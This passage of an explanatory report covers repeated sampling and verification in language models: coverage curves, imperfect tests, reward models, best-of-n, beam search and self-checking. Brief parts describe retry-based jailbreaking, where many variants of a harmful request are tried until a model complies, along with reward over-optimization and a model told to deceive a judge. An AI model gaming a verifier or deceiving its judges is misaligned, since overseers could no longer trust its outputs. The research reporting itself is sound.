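They checked the explanation against Brown and colleagues' Pythia results on MATH, and against data on jailbreaking, where people try many variations of a harmful request until a model complies. The failure rate on individual problems and requests fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Llama 3 8B was an exception in the jailbreaking data, where its average failure rate fell faster than a power law. Every request worked within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no tail of nearly impossible requests to slow the decline.

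Because the problems vary this much in difficulty, the average success rate is a poor guide to how much retries will help. The smaller Llama solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that ten attempts produce at least one correct answer for 61% of the problems. The figure would be 96% if all the problems were equally hard, but the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

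Current models show the same pattern. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gave nine models four attempts each at software tasks in which an agent has to keep building on its own code. The last column of this table shows what four attempts would have covered if a model's success rate were the same on every task:

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts | Four attempts, equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 55.9% |
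| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 34.7% |

On the defensive security tasks of *CWE-bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 scored 67.1% with one attempt and 79.2% with four. If all the tasks had been equally difficult, four attempts would have given 98.8%.

Gemini 4 Argon starts well behind Fable 5.1 in the table and ends ahead of it because its successes are spread over more tasks. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) reports a similar reversal on questions about laboratory protocols. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 scored about the same with one attempt. When the best of ten attempts counted, Kimi K3 gained 31.5% of the credit it had missed, while the three GPT-5.6 models gained between 19.6% and 22.5%. Models that gained less tended to be more predictable, which helps someone who asks only once but is a drawback in a loop. The comparison assumes that a scientist can recognize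 the best of the ten answers.

Extrapolating these curves is risky because so much depends on the hardest problems. Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n attempts per problem generally determine average coverage only up to n attempts, however many problems of the same sort the benchmark includes. If a model fails a problem 16 times in a row, its success rate on that problem could be 1%, which would almost guarantee at least one success in 1,000 attempts, or it could be zero.

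Singh and Singh used Brown and colleagues' data to work out which failure rates at 1,000 attempts would be consistent with the results from 16 attempts. In the four cases they examined, the highest consistent rate ranged from 1.5 times to more than 2,600 times the lowest. Any forecast for more attempts than were measured therefore relies on an assumption about the hard problems.

### The ceiling that an incomplete test sets

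When a test is available, a loop can draw answers until one passes. By the odds formula, rewritten as a probability, the answer that the loop finally returns is right with probability

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The number of attempts does not appear here, so a bigger budget cannot raise the result.

Suppose the model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, and a test accepts every right answer and only 1% of wrong ones. With p = 0.01, a = 1 and b = 0.01, the formula gives 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0099), so about 50% of the accepted answers are right. The test rejects 99% of wrong answers, but wrong answers are 99 times as common as right ones, so about as many wrong answers as right ones pass.

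With a small budget the problem is hard to notice. Here is how often the loop returns a right answer within a given number of attempts, compared with a loop that has a perfect test:

| Attempts | Test with b = 0.01 | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 43.5% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 50.3% | over 99.9% |

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that false positives can lower the loop's accuracy by at most k times b, where k is the number of attempts and b is the test's false-positive rate. With ten attempts and a 1% rate, that is 10 percentage points. Someone who tried only ten attempts would think the test was nearly perfect and might expect more attempts to bring further gains.

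The ceiling also depends on a. In the example above, a test that rejected half of all right answers would lower the ceiling from 50% to 34%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) argues that rejecting right answers is less of a problem, because the loop can draw more. That holds only if the test never accepts a wrong answer, since otherwise each extra draw is another chance for a wrong answer to get through.

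Real tests sometimes reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems have tests that can give different results on the same code. In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct.

### What Stroebl and colleagues found

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling by checking a weak test against a better one. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short Python exercises, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests to the same exercises. They used the original tests as the verifier and counted a program as right only if it also passed the extended ones. They drew at least 200 programs per exercise on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, from models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o.

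One HumanEval exercise is to return the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also turned every number into a whole number. The program passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended tests, which included decimals. Other programs broke on empty lists or ran too slowly on large inputs.

The weaker the model, the more of its passing programs were wrong, and this held across model families. Many weak models could not have matched the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt, however many attempts they made. Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests, which were common. On 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of 321 MBPP exercises, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

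*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reanalyzed these programs and reports an apparently opposite result. On HumanEval, 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. The paper presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but their main result concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong, while the later paper measures b, the share of wrong programs that pass.

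Both trends can hold at once. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, and the tests accept every right program. With the two values of b above, 88% of the weak model's passing programs are right and 95% of the strong model's. GPT-4o's wrong programs pass the tests more often, presumably because their errors are subtler, but it writes far fewer of them.

So far a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer, but code that passes its tests and contains a hidden bug can be worse than no code. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave 1 point for a correct program, 0 if no program passed, and a penalty of up to 8 points for a wrong program that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on the number of attempts was five or fewer for all the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though they did not penalize computation. Across their experiments the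 best limit was often below 10.

More attempts can do harm because some exercises are easy and others are hard. In the simplified model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of HumanEval exercises are easy. Llama solves the easy exercises 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones.

With those figures, a program that passes on the first attempt is right 84% of the time. If the first attempt fails, the exercise is probably hard, so a program that passes on the second attempt is right only 58% of the time, and one that passes on the third is right 42% of the time. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the loop should stop after two attempts. If the harm is more than about five times the good, the model isn't worth using for these exercises.

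The formula for the ceiling applies to any loop of this kind, but the numbers come from short exercises, human-written tests that covered few cases, and models from 2024 or earlier. The best number of attempts varied even among those models. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why false positives built up slowly for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, which made more attempts worthwhile when mistakes did little harm.

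Their results also matter for the gains on SWE-bench Lite, where Brown and colleagues used the same tests to pick the fixes and to grade them. A wrong fix that passed the tests would have counted as correct. At least one attempt passed on 56% of the issues, but the model may have actually fixed fewer.

A verifier that never accepts a wrong program removes the ceiling. In *WybeCoder* (2026), models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs together with proofs that the programs meet their specifications. Success showed no sign of levelling off over several orders of magnitude of computation. But when GPT-5 agents divided a proof into smaller goals and shared their progress, continuing one attempt was a better use of computation than starting a second, up to about 1,200 model calls.

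### When no attempt is right

Even a perfect test can pick out a right answer only if the generator produces one, so this method needs coverage as well as a generator-verifier gap. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a theory in which the generator's coverage and the verifier's error rates together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible result.

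In *Probing Structural Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models with Algebraic Trapdoors*, Rivin (2026) built problems with an extremely wide generator-verifier gap. Each problem lists a few 3×3 integer matrices with determinant 1. Multiplying these matrices and their inverses in every possible way produces a subgroup of the group of all such matrices. In the hardest family of problems, the task is to find the subgroup's index, the number of shifted copies needed to fill the whole group.

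Rivin starts from hidden data from which a formula gives the answer, then scrambles the matrices until their entries can reach about 10^40. Checking an answer takes at most a millisecond. On two problems from easier families, Google's Gemini found the answer in about 30 seconds and OpenAI's GPT Pro in about 15 minutes. On the one index problem he reports, neither model gave a correct answer at any budget he tried. GPT ran for 152 minutes and replied that it didn't know, and Gemini stopped with an error.

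This is weak evidence that the answer was out of reach, since it comes from one problem and one reported run per model. GPT had computed a candidate index by a method that gives the right answer for this problem. It did not submit the candidate because it could not prove that the subgroup contained certain matrices, and nobody knows a general algorithm for deciding that. A loop with access to Rivin's check could have submitted the candidate and might well have succeeded.

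The check is fast only because Rivin already knows the answer. Like the answer keys Wei mentions, it is useful for grading and training but no help with a problem that nobody has solved. Keys can also be wrong. In a simpler set of problems, Rivin had recorded an answer of 6 where GPT's answer of 12 was correct. When the larger Llama made 10,000 attempts at each of Brown and colleagues' GSM8K problems, it failed on only one, and the key's answer to that problem was wrong.

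CodeContests gives better evidence that coverage can be the limit, because its tests are quick to run and the researchers made many attempts. None of the eight Pythia models solved any problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect this is because Pythia saw less code in training. Singh and Singh found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved 87 of the 140 problems. Faulty tests may explain some of those failures. For the rest, 10,000 failures in a row suggest a success rate below about 3 in 10,000, but they cannot show whether it is zero.

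Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of adding a second model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B across MATH problems. Mixing the two added 1.6 percentage points, compared with the roughly 5 it would have added if their failures were independent. Even 175 different systems, each submitting one attempt per issue, left 26 of the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified unsolved.

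## Searching with a learned checker

A model that almost never gets a long solution entirely right may still get many of its steps right. A loop can exploit this if it has a verifier for unfinished answers. Tests are of little use because an unfinished program seldom runs, and most questions have no test. Developers therefore train models to judge answers. A trained verifier can score any text, finished or not, but its scores are predictions. A loop that searches for high scores will also find answers that the verifier overrates.

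### Training a model to judge

A reward model takes a question and an answer and outputs a number. Developers usually train it on comparisons. People look at two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and training adjusts the scores r until the formula

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

fits their choices as well as possible. An answer that leads by one point should win about 73% of the time. Where there is an answer key, developers can instead train the model to predict whether an answer is correct.

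A process verifier scores partial answers. People can mark every step of a solution as right or wrong, but this is slow. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, describe a common alternative that needs grades only for finished answers:

1. The generator writes many complete answers.
2. A test or an answer key grades each one, for example 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
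3. A model learns to predict the final grade from the beginning of the answer alone, by minimizing the squared error.

With enough data, the prediction approaches the share of the generator's continuations that end in a correct answer. This share is the value of the partial answer, and it resembles the estimate v in AlphaGo Zero, which also learned from final results. A correct step can have a low value if the generator is bad at the steps that follow.

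If a loop had exact values, it could choose each next step with probability proportional to the generator's probability for that step times the value of the result. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the loop would then produce only right answers, with exactly the same relative frequencies as the generator. But computing exact values is usually intractable, so in practice loops use learned approximations.

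### What a check at every step saves

Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, the generator gets each step right half the time, and one wrong step spoils the answer. A complete attempt is right with probability 1/2^20, or about one in a million. A loop that can check only finished answers needs about 1.05 million attempts on average, or 21 million steps. A loop with a perfect check for each step can redraw a step until it is right, which takes two draws per step on average, or 40 for the whole solution.

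Rohatgi and colleagues give the general form. If a loop checks only finished answers, the computation it needs grows with the largest factor by which it must raise the probability of any complete answer. If it has exact values for partial answers, the computation grows with the largest such factor for a single step, multiplied by the number of steps. In the example, these factors are 2^20 for a complete answer and 2 for a single step. With H steps, the factor for a complete answer can reach 2^H, while the factor for a single step stays at 2.

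Now let the step verifier make mistakes. It accepts every right step, but also 5% of wrong ones. An accepted step is then right with probability

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 95.2%

and all 20 are right with probability 0.952^20, or about 38%. That may look poor for a verifier with a 5% false positive rate, but the same rate does far more damage at the end. A verifier that saw only finished answers and accepted 5% of the wrong ones would let through about 52,000 wrong answers for every right one. Right steps are common and right answers are rare, so an error in checking steps costs much less.

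If the loop also has a perfect check for finished answers, it can start again whenever a chain fails. It needs 2.7 chains on average, or about 100 step draws in total, still far fewer than 21 million.

Longer solutions need a better step verifier. A 100-step chain accepted by the verifier in the example would be entirely correct less than 1% of the time. For 20-step chains to be entirely correct 90% of the time, only about one in 190 of the steps the verifier accepts could be wrong.

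The example is tidier than real reasoning, in which a solver can recover from a slip, and a valid step can lead nowhere.

### Beam search, and when plain sampling overtakes it

Beam search is a common way to use a process verifier. It keeps a fixed number of partial answers, W, and extends each in several ways. It then scores all the extensions, keeps the best W and repeats until the answers are complete. Beam search never revisits a partial answer it has discarded, unlike the kind of tree search used in Go, which can return to a neglected branch.

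Beam search can fail even when the values are exact. In an example adapted from Rohatgi and colleagues, the generator writes random 20-digit strings of zeros and ones. Every string that begins with 1 earns 1/512 of a point. A string that begins with 0 earns a full point if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. The average reward after an opening 0 is 1/1,024, half the reward after an opening 1. So with any W up to 512, beam search discards every string beginning with 0 by the tenth digit and earns 1/512 of a point.

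A loop that picks digits at random in proportion to the same values earns the full point a third of the time. The values measure how well the generator would do on its own from each beginning. Beam search uses them as if they measured how well the search could do from there, and the two are very different after an opening 0.

Learned values add errors of their own. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared guided search with plain repeated sampling, using DeepSeekMath and Mistral models. In one comparison, search guided by a process reward model did over 20% better with a single sample, but its lead shrank as the number of samples grew. In another, search guided by a value model fell behind plain sampling at 4 samples and was about 20% worse at 32.

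A likely reason is that search discards good beginnings. If the verifier consistently scores the right approach to a problem too low, guided search drops that approach every time, however many samples it draws. Plain sampling still produces it occasionally. A verifier that makes this error on a fifth of the problems would limit guided search to 80% coverage, however much computation the search used.

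The losses were worse on harder problems, where verifiers also tend to be less reliable. Guided search helped most on problems of moderate difficulty, which is consistent, as the paper notes, with an earlier result by Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024). Presumably a few unguided attempts are enough for easy problems, while attempts at the hardest ones contain little good work for a verifier to find. This breakdown by difficulty measures coverage, so it leaves out picking the right answer at the end, which requires a verifier in any case.

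Sampling more answers can also work better when combined with more verification. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) found its largest gains when it increased both.

### When more selection makes answers worse

Best-of-n scores only complete answers, so it never discards a good beginning before the answer is finished. But the highest-scoring of many answers may be one that the verifier scored far too high.

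This does not matter much if quality and score both follow a normal distribution. Let G be the true quality of an answer and P its score, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with correlation ρ between them. Then

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) · Z

where Z is normal and independent of P. Choosing the answer with the highest P has no effect on Z, which still averages zero, so the winner's expected quality is

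ρ × (expected maximum of n normal draws)

The expected gain is the correlation multiplied by the expected maximum, which is why a correlation of 0.5 halved the gain in the simulation mentioned earlier. Making up for that takes many more candidates because the expected maximum grows slowly, from 1.54 for 10 draws to 3.24 for 1,000. A verifier with that correlation needs a little under 600 candidates to match a perfect verifier's choice from 10. *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, which proves the formula, also gives a simpler rule, n^(1/ρ²), but it holds only for very large n and would give 10,000 here.

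Extra candidates never do harm in this model, but a small change to the errors reverses that. Suppose the verifier's score equals the true quality, except that one answer in 1,000, good or bad, gets a score of 10. In practice no answer earns a 10 honestly. The correlation between score and quality is still 0.95. But if the batch contains one of these answers, the loop returns it, and its quality is average. The expected gains, in standard deviations, are:

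| Candidates | Perfect verifier | Normal errors, ρ = 0.95 | Rare large errors, ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.47 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.39 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.09 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.67 | 0.00 |

When the verifier makes rare large errors, the gain peaks at around 150 candidates and then disappears. Testing the verifier on 100 random answers would probably reveal no errors.

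Heavy-tailed errors, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, can have the same effect. The very highest scores are then more likely to come from huge errors than from exceptional quality. If the errors are unrelated to quality, and quality is not heavy-tailed, selecting more and more strictly eventually brings the expected gain back to zero.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton reported the best-known case of such a decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). As *Proof-Carrying Cognition* summarizes it, they optimized against a fixed reward model, and the score it gave kept rising while true quality peaked and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking.

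*Proof-Carrying Cognition* reproduced the curve on a toy task of finding hidden programs made of four operations. A candidate's true score was the share of eight test inputs for which it gave the right output. The learned verifier used only surface features, such as which operations appeared. When the winner was chosen by running the programs, its true score rose from 0.08 with one candidate to 0.83 with 2,048. When the learned verifier chose the winner, its true score peaked near 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048.

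The collapse did not recur in a larger version of the task, which had about 10 billion possible programs. With a weak verifier, the score levelled off at about 0.19 from 256 candidates on, and with a stronger one it was still improving at 4,096. So the decline is not inevitable, at least at these sample sizes.

Correlation was also a poor guide to the gain. In the larger task, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved 32% of a perfect verifier's gain. Language models that judged Python programs without running them had a correlation of 0.12, yet achieved 74% with 32 candidates. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so a verifier that gives many answers nearly the same score can have a low correlation and still rank good answers at the top. For the same reason, rescaling the scores to improve calibration cannot change which answer is chosen.

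Overrated answers can turn up even when the generator hasn't been trained to fool the judge. In the same experiments, the most overrated of 32 ordinary programs scored 0.53 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Programs written by a model that was told to deceive the judge scored 0.21 too low, partly because most of them were correct.

### How many candidates are too many

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how far best-of-n can fall short of a good way of answering. Their bound uses two quantities. C measures how much more probable that way of answering makes its answers than the generator does, and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the generator's answers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

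C/n + ε√n

The first term shrinks as the loop draws more candidates, because it becomes more likely to find a good answer. The second grows because the average error can be small even when the errors on rare answers are large. If ε is 0.01 and scores run from 0 to 1, the reward model could be off by a full point on one answer in 10,000 and exactly right on the rest. A loop that draws 10 candidates will almost never encounter that answer, while one that draws 10,000 probably will. In general, errors confined to one answer in n can be as large as ε√n. Huang and colleagues also prove that the shortfall grows this way for some generators and reward models.

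The best n is roughly (C/ε)^(2/3), but a user seldom knows C or ε for a particular question. Even with the best n, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks only as ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method has one proportional to ε. When ε is 0.01, the two shortfalls are about 0.046 and 0.01, again ignoring constants.

Huang and colleagues propose a method that reaches the better rate. It sets a threshold from the scores of all the candidates, then accepts an answer with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. The loop is then unlikely to return a single overrated answer among thousands. A separate parameter sets how cautious the method is, and for any fixed setting the guarantee holds however large n becomes.

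The tests used mathematics and science questions, with up to 8,192 candidates. On GSM8K, with the small model Phi-3-Mini as generator and a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-8,192 was 5.6% less accurate than a single answer, while the cautious method was about as accurate as a single answer (+0.9%). With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and the cautious method 12.4%.

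So a better reward model mattered more than a better selection rule. Many of the differences between the two methods were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the cautious method, because it uses that method's best setting but keeps n at 8,192 for best-of-n.

### Combining weak verifiers

A loop can also improve the verifier by labelling the answers the verifier picks and retraining it on those labels. In the toy task of *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, 150 labels on programs the verifier had chosen helped more than 1,500 labels on random programs. In the larger version, 300 labels on chosen programs helped more than 3,000 on random ones. Labels on chosen programs help more because they concentrate on the answers the verifier ranks highest, where its errors do the most harm. On human-written Python code the advantage disappeared, apparently because the verifier was so weak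 that its choices were uninformative.

Another option is to combine verifiers with different weaknesses. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* scored answers from Llama 3.3 70B with 33 reward models and language model judges. Their success rates at picking right answers differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, but a plain average weights them all equally. Weights learned from a full set of correct labels raised the success rate by up to 11.2 points over the plain average. But learning the weights from only 1% of those labels lowered accuracy by 20.1% on average.

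The paper's method, called Weaver, estimates most of what it needs from how often the verifiers agree. In a simplified version, each verifier judges correctly with a fixed probability α, and their errors are independent. Two verifiers then agree with probability

A₁₂ = α₁α₂ + (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)

which rearranges to

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2α₁ − 1)(2α₂ − 1)

Three verifiers give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. Suppose the first and second agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. If all three do better than chance, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%. This calculation needs no labelled answers. The full method lets a verifier have different accuracies on right and wrong answers, uses a small labelled sample to estimate how many answers are right overall, and drops the least reliable verifiers.

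Weaver reached an average accuracy of 87.7% across several reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, about the same as OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, for which the paper reports 86.7% in one place and 88.2% in another. Weaver beat a plain average of the verifiers' scores by 17.1% and majority voting by 13.5%.

These results show that a group of unreliable verifiers can provide a good deal of usable information. But Weaver assumes that their errors are independent. If several reward models share a flaw, they give high scores to the same wrong answers, and Weaver counts that agreement as evidence that they are accurate.

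Running dozens of large verifiers on every candidate also takes a lot of compute, so the researchers distilled the combined scores into a single 400-million-parameter model. This model kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut verification compute by up to 99.97%.

### Going back a step

Weaver works on complete answers, while Rohatgi and colleagues studied what a loop gains in step-by-step search from being able to delete its own steps. In one of their examples, the process verifier's scores lag one step behind, so a bad step lowers the score only after the next step. This verifier doesn't help a loop that only moves forward, because every option has the same score when the loop has to choose, but a loop that can backtrack can use the delayed score to go back and delete the bad step.

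Small errors can also build up in a loop that never backtracks. In another example, every string of *a*'s and *b*'s is correct, but the verifier overrates any string ending in *a* by 10%. The loop then writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This is hard to notice in a short string, but in a string of 10,000 letters the surplus of *a*'s is nearly five times as large as the usual random variation.

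Their algorithm, VGB, moves at random among partial answers. At each move it can add a step or delete the last one:

- The weight for adding a particular step is the generator's probability for that step times the score of the longer answer.
- The weight for deleting the last step is the score of the current partial answer.

With exact values, the value of a partial answer is the average value of its continuations, so the weights for all possible additions add up to the weight for deleting the last step. The walk then goes forward and back equally often. If the verifier has overrated the last step but scores the continuations more accurately, their total weight is less than the weight for deleting, and the loop will probably delete the step.

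This wandering takes time, because a random walk that is equally likely to go either way needs about H² moves to cover H steps. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that about H² moves are enough for one run of VGB if every score is within a fixed factor of the true value and the final grade is exact. It may take about H runs before one ends on a finished answer, so the total is about H³ moves, though a known modification reduces it to about H². The finished answers then follow the distribution of the generator's right answers as closely as one likes, even if the scores of partial answers are off by a factor of two. H³ is much more than the 2H draws needed with a perfect step verifier, but for long answers it is far less than 2^H.

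The guarantee requires more accuracy than ordinary training ensures. Training on the generator's own answers keeps the average error low on those answers, which are mostly wrong when the problem is hard. This is provably not enough for any algorithm, because a verifier can be almost perfect on average and still give no guidance on the rare beginnings that lead to a right answer. A weaker guarantee does not require every score to be accurate, but it still requires the average error along right answers to be limited.

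Their experiments were small. In one, a language model trained from scratch had to close sequences of brackets, starting from openings unlike most of its training data. With about the same number of generator calls, no version of step-by-step best-of-n or rejection sampling they tried beat VGB on both accuracy and the variety of correct answers. In another, a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function. The lengths of VGB's test cases matched the target distribution better than those of a loop that only moved forward, but the two methods were about equal in the types of object they used and the number of different test cases they produced.

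On a task designed so that the verifier's useful feedback came late, VGB also found correct answers faster, and its advantage grew with answer length. In most of the other experiments, it needed more computation than the simpler methods.

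## A model that checks its own answers

A reward model needs human comparisons or an answer key before it can score answers. It would take much less work to show a language model its own answer and ask whether it is right. The model would be both generator and verifier, and the loop would need no outside feedback.

Checking its own answers in a loop improves a model's results if the model rates its right answers higher, on average, than its wrong answers to the same question. This holds even though a model with a false belief may write the false answer and then approve it.

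### An early measurement

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compared how well the same model generates, judges and criticizes. They trained OpenAI models to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and also to judge and criticize such summaries. They then measured each ability by the quality of the answers it led to:

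- **Generation:** the average quality of a single answer.
- **Discrimination:** the quality of the better of two answers, where the model picks the one it thinks less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Critique:** the quality of the better of two answers, where the model criticizes both and a person decides which criticism is more serious.

Both answers respond to the same question, so a model can't score well just by telling easy questions from hard ones. Even if a judge always picked the better answer, its picks would score only 75% against the first answer, because half the time the first answer is the better one and the comparison is a tie, which counts as half a win.

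Discrimination and critique both gave better results than a single answer on the summaries and on four artificial tasks with exact answers, except with models that could not do the task at all.

Discrimination worked better than critique on summaries and logic puzzles, so the models could often pick out a flawed answer without being able to name the flaw. On summaries, this difference did not shrink as models got larger. Critique worked better on adding six-digit numbers, helped by an exact checker that discarded invalid criticisms.

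The models had learned to judge from human examples, so the gains come partly from information that people supplied. People also graded the summaries, and human graders miss some flaws. In the same study, people found about 50% more flaws with the help of a model's criticisms.

### What models gain without that training

Song and colleagues removed most of this help by testing base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They drew 128 answers to each question and had the same model check each answer once. One kind of check used the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". Another had the model write out its reasoning, then give a score. A third ran a knockout tournament between answers.

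The table shows results for four sizes of Qwen-2, a family of open models from Alibaba. Each cell lists the accuracy of a single answer, followed by the gain from self-checking in percentage points. The model checked its mathematics and Sudoku answers through written reasoning, and its trivia answers by the probability it assigned to "Correct".

| Parameters | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | Trivia (Natural Questions) | 4×4 Sudoku |
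|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2%, +0.6 | 6.5%, −0.1 | 0.7%, −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8%, +2.8 | 13.9%, 0.0 | 0.6%, 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 76.4%, +2.0 | 29.1%, +0.8 | 2.1%, −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 81.7%, +2.1 | 41.5%, +0.3 | 8.8%, +17.0 |

On the mathematics questions, the gain in points shows no clear trend with model size, partly because the larger models have fewer errors left to remove. Song and colleagues therefore also divided the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. This relative gap was 1.6%, 10.0%, 13.7% and 14.3% for the four models. They report that, with suitable checks, this gap rises steadily with the compute used in training. But in the older Qwen-1.5 family, the 7-billion-parameter model had a smaller relative gap than the 4-billion-parameter model, and versions trained to follow instructions did not always show the trend.

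In Song and colleagues' experiments, whether the smallest Qwen-2 improved on GSM8K depended on how the loop used the model's ratings of its own answers. The model rated each answer by the probability of "Correct". Accuracy rose by 4.6 points when the loop kept the highest-rated answers to each question, but fell by 6.6 points when it kept every answer rated above 0.8. The ratings carried some information, so the results are less clear-cut than the paper's conclusion that small models cannot improve themselves.

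Models also scored their own answers leniently. On a scale from 1 to 10, every model's most common score was 10. But different kinds of check often disagreed, and combining them helped. The largest Qwen-2 gained at most 2.5 points on GSM8K from any one of three checks, and 3.7 points when the loop kept only answers that passed all three.

### An easy check that most models cannot do

The Sudoku results are the most surprising. Checking a finished 4×4 grid requires looking at only 12 groups of four cells, yet most models gained nothing from checking their own answers. The largest Qwen-2 and Llama 3.1 70B were among the few that did.

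Checking its own answers nearly tripled Qwen-2 72B's accuracy, from 8.8% to 25.8%, which is a large gain for a self-check. But about three-quarters of the grids it kept were wrong, and a few lines of ordinary code would have rejected all the wrong ones.

So a check that is easy in the complexity-theory sense helps only if the verifier can carry it out. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many worked checks of mathematics during training but few of Sudoku. They proposed this after the fact and did not test it, but it would explain why models that could not check Sudoku gained more on mathematics. It also means that a task's place on Brown's spectrum from Sudoku to the capital of Bhutan does not determine whether a model can check its own work.

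### Recognizing a fact before recalling it

Song and colleagues expected no gain on trivia, because a model that hasn't learned who wrote a book can't find out by checking its own answer. Their results on 3,610 questions were consistent with this. No model gained as much as one percentage point, and some did worse.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of generator-verifier gap. A computational gap exists where finding a solution takes more work than checking it, as in Sudoku. An aesthetic gap exists where someone can recognize great prose but cannot write it. A factual gap is like being unable to remember a name but picking it out of a list.

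The researchers invented 150 facts so that they could control what a model had seen. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten paraphrases of each fact. After each pass through the data, they tested whether the models could state each fact, confirm it and reject a false version.

Every model got better at judging answers before it got better at stating them. At one stage a model could reliably tell the right cure from a wrong one but could almost never name it. More training then closed the gap, though one small model, Phi-4 Mini, still had a gap at the end. When the models were later trained on unrelated facts, they soon lost the ability to state the old ones but kept much of their ability to judge them.

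Davidson and colleagues also changed some of the facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models then generated only the new answers, but when checking answers, they labeled both the new and old ones correct. A loop that relied on such a model to check facts would let outdated answers through.

GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on real facts from 2002 to 2024. The facts were stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which have high, medium and low coverage on the web. The models could both state well-covered facts and judge whether a given answer was right. They could judge but not state some facts in the middle, and could do neither for the most obscure ones. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 stated the right score 50% of the time, accepted it 80% of the time and rejected an altered score 88% of the time.

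Suppose two people disagree about such a score and one of them is right. If GPT 5.4's judgments of the two scores are independent, it accepts only the right score with probability 0.80 × 0.88, or 70%, and only the wrong one with probability 0.20 × 0.12, or 2.4%. Otherwise it accepts both or neither.

### Why both findings on facts can hold

The two studies measured different things because Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, while Song and colleagues had the model choose among its own.

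This matters first because a model is probably worse at rejecting its own mistakes. By the odds formula, if half the scores were right before checking, the basketball figures would make 87% of the accepted scores right. But the 12% false positive rate comes from scores that the researchers altered. A model that states a wrong score presumably rates that score as plausible, and may well accept it when checking.

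Results on the Billboard Hot 100 music chart support this. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a particular song held a particular rank in a given week. The models accepted more plausible wrong answers more often. They rejected the song that held that rank a week earlier or later less often than they rejected random songs from the top ten.

The second reason is that a loop cannot select a fact that the model recognizes but never states. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, songs' record labels and books' authors. They drew 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether an answer is right.

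On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer to the list by hand. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, even though the model had never produced it.

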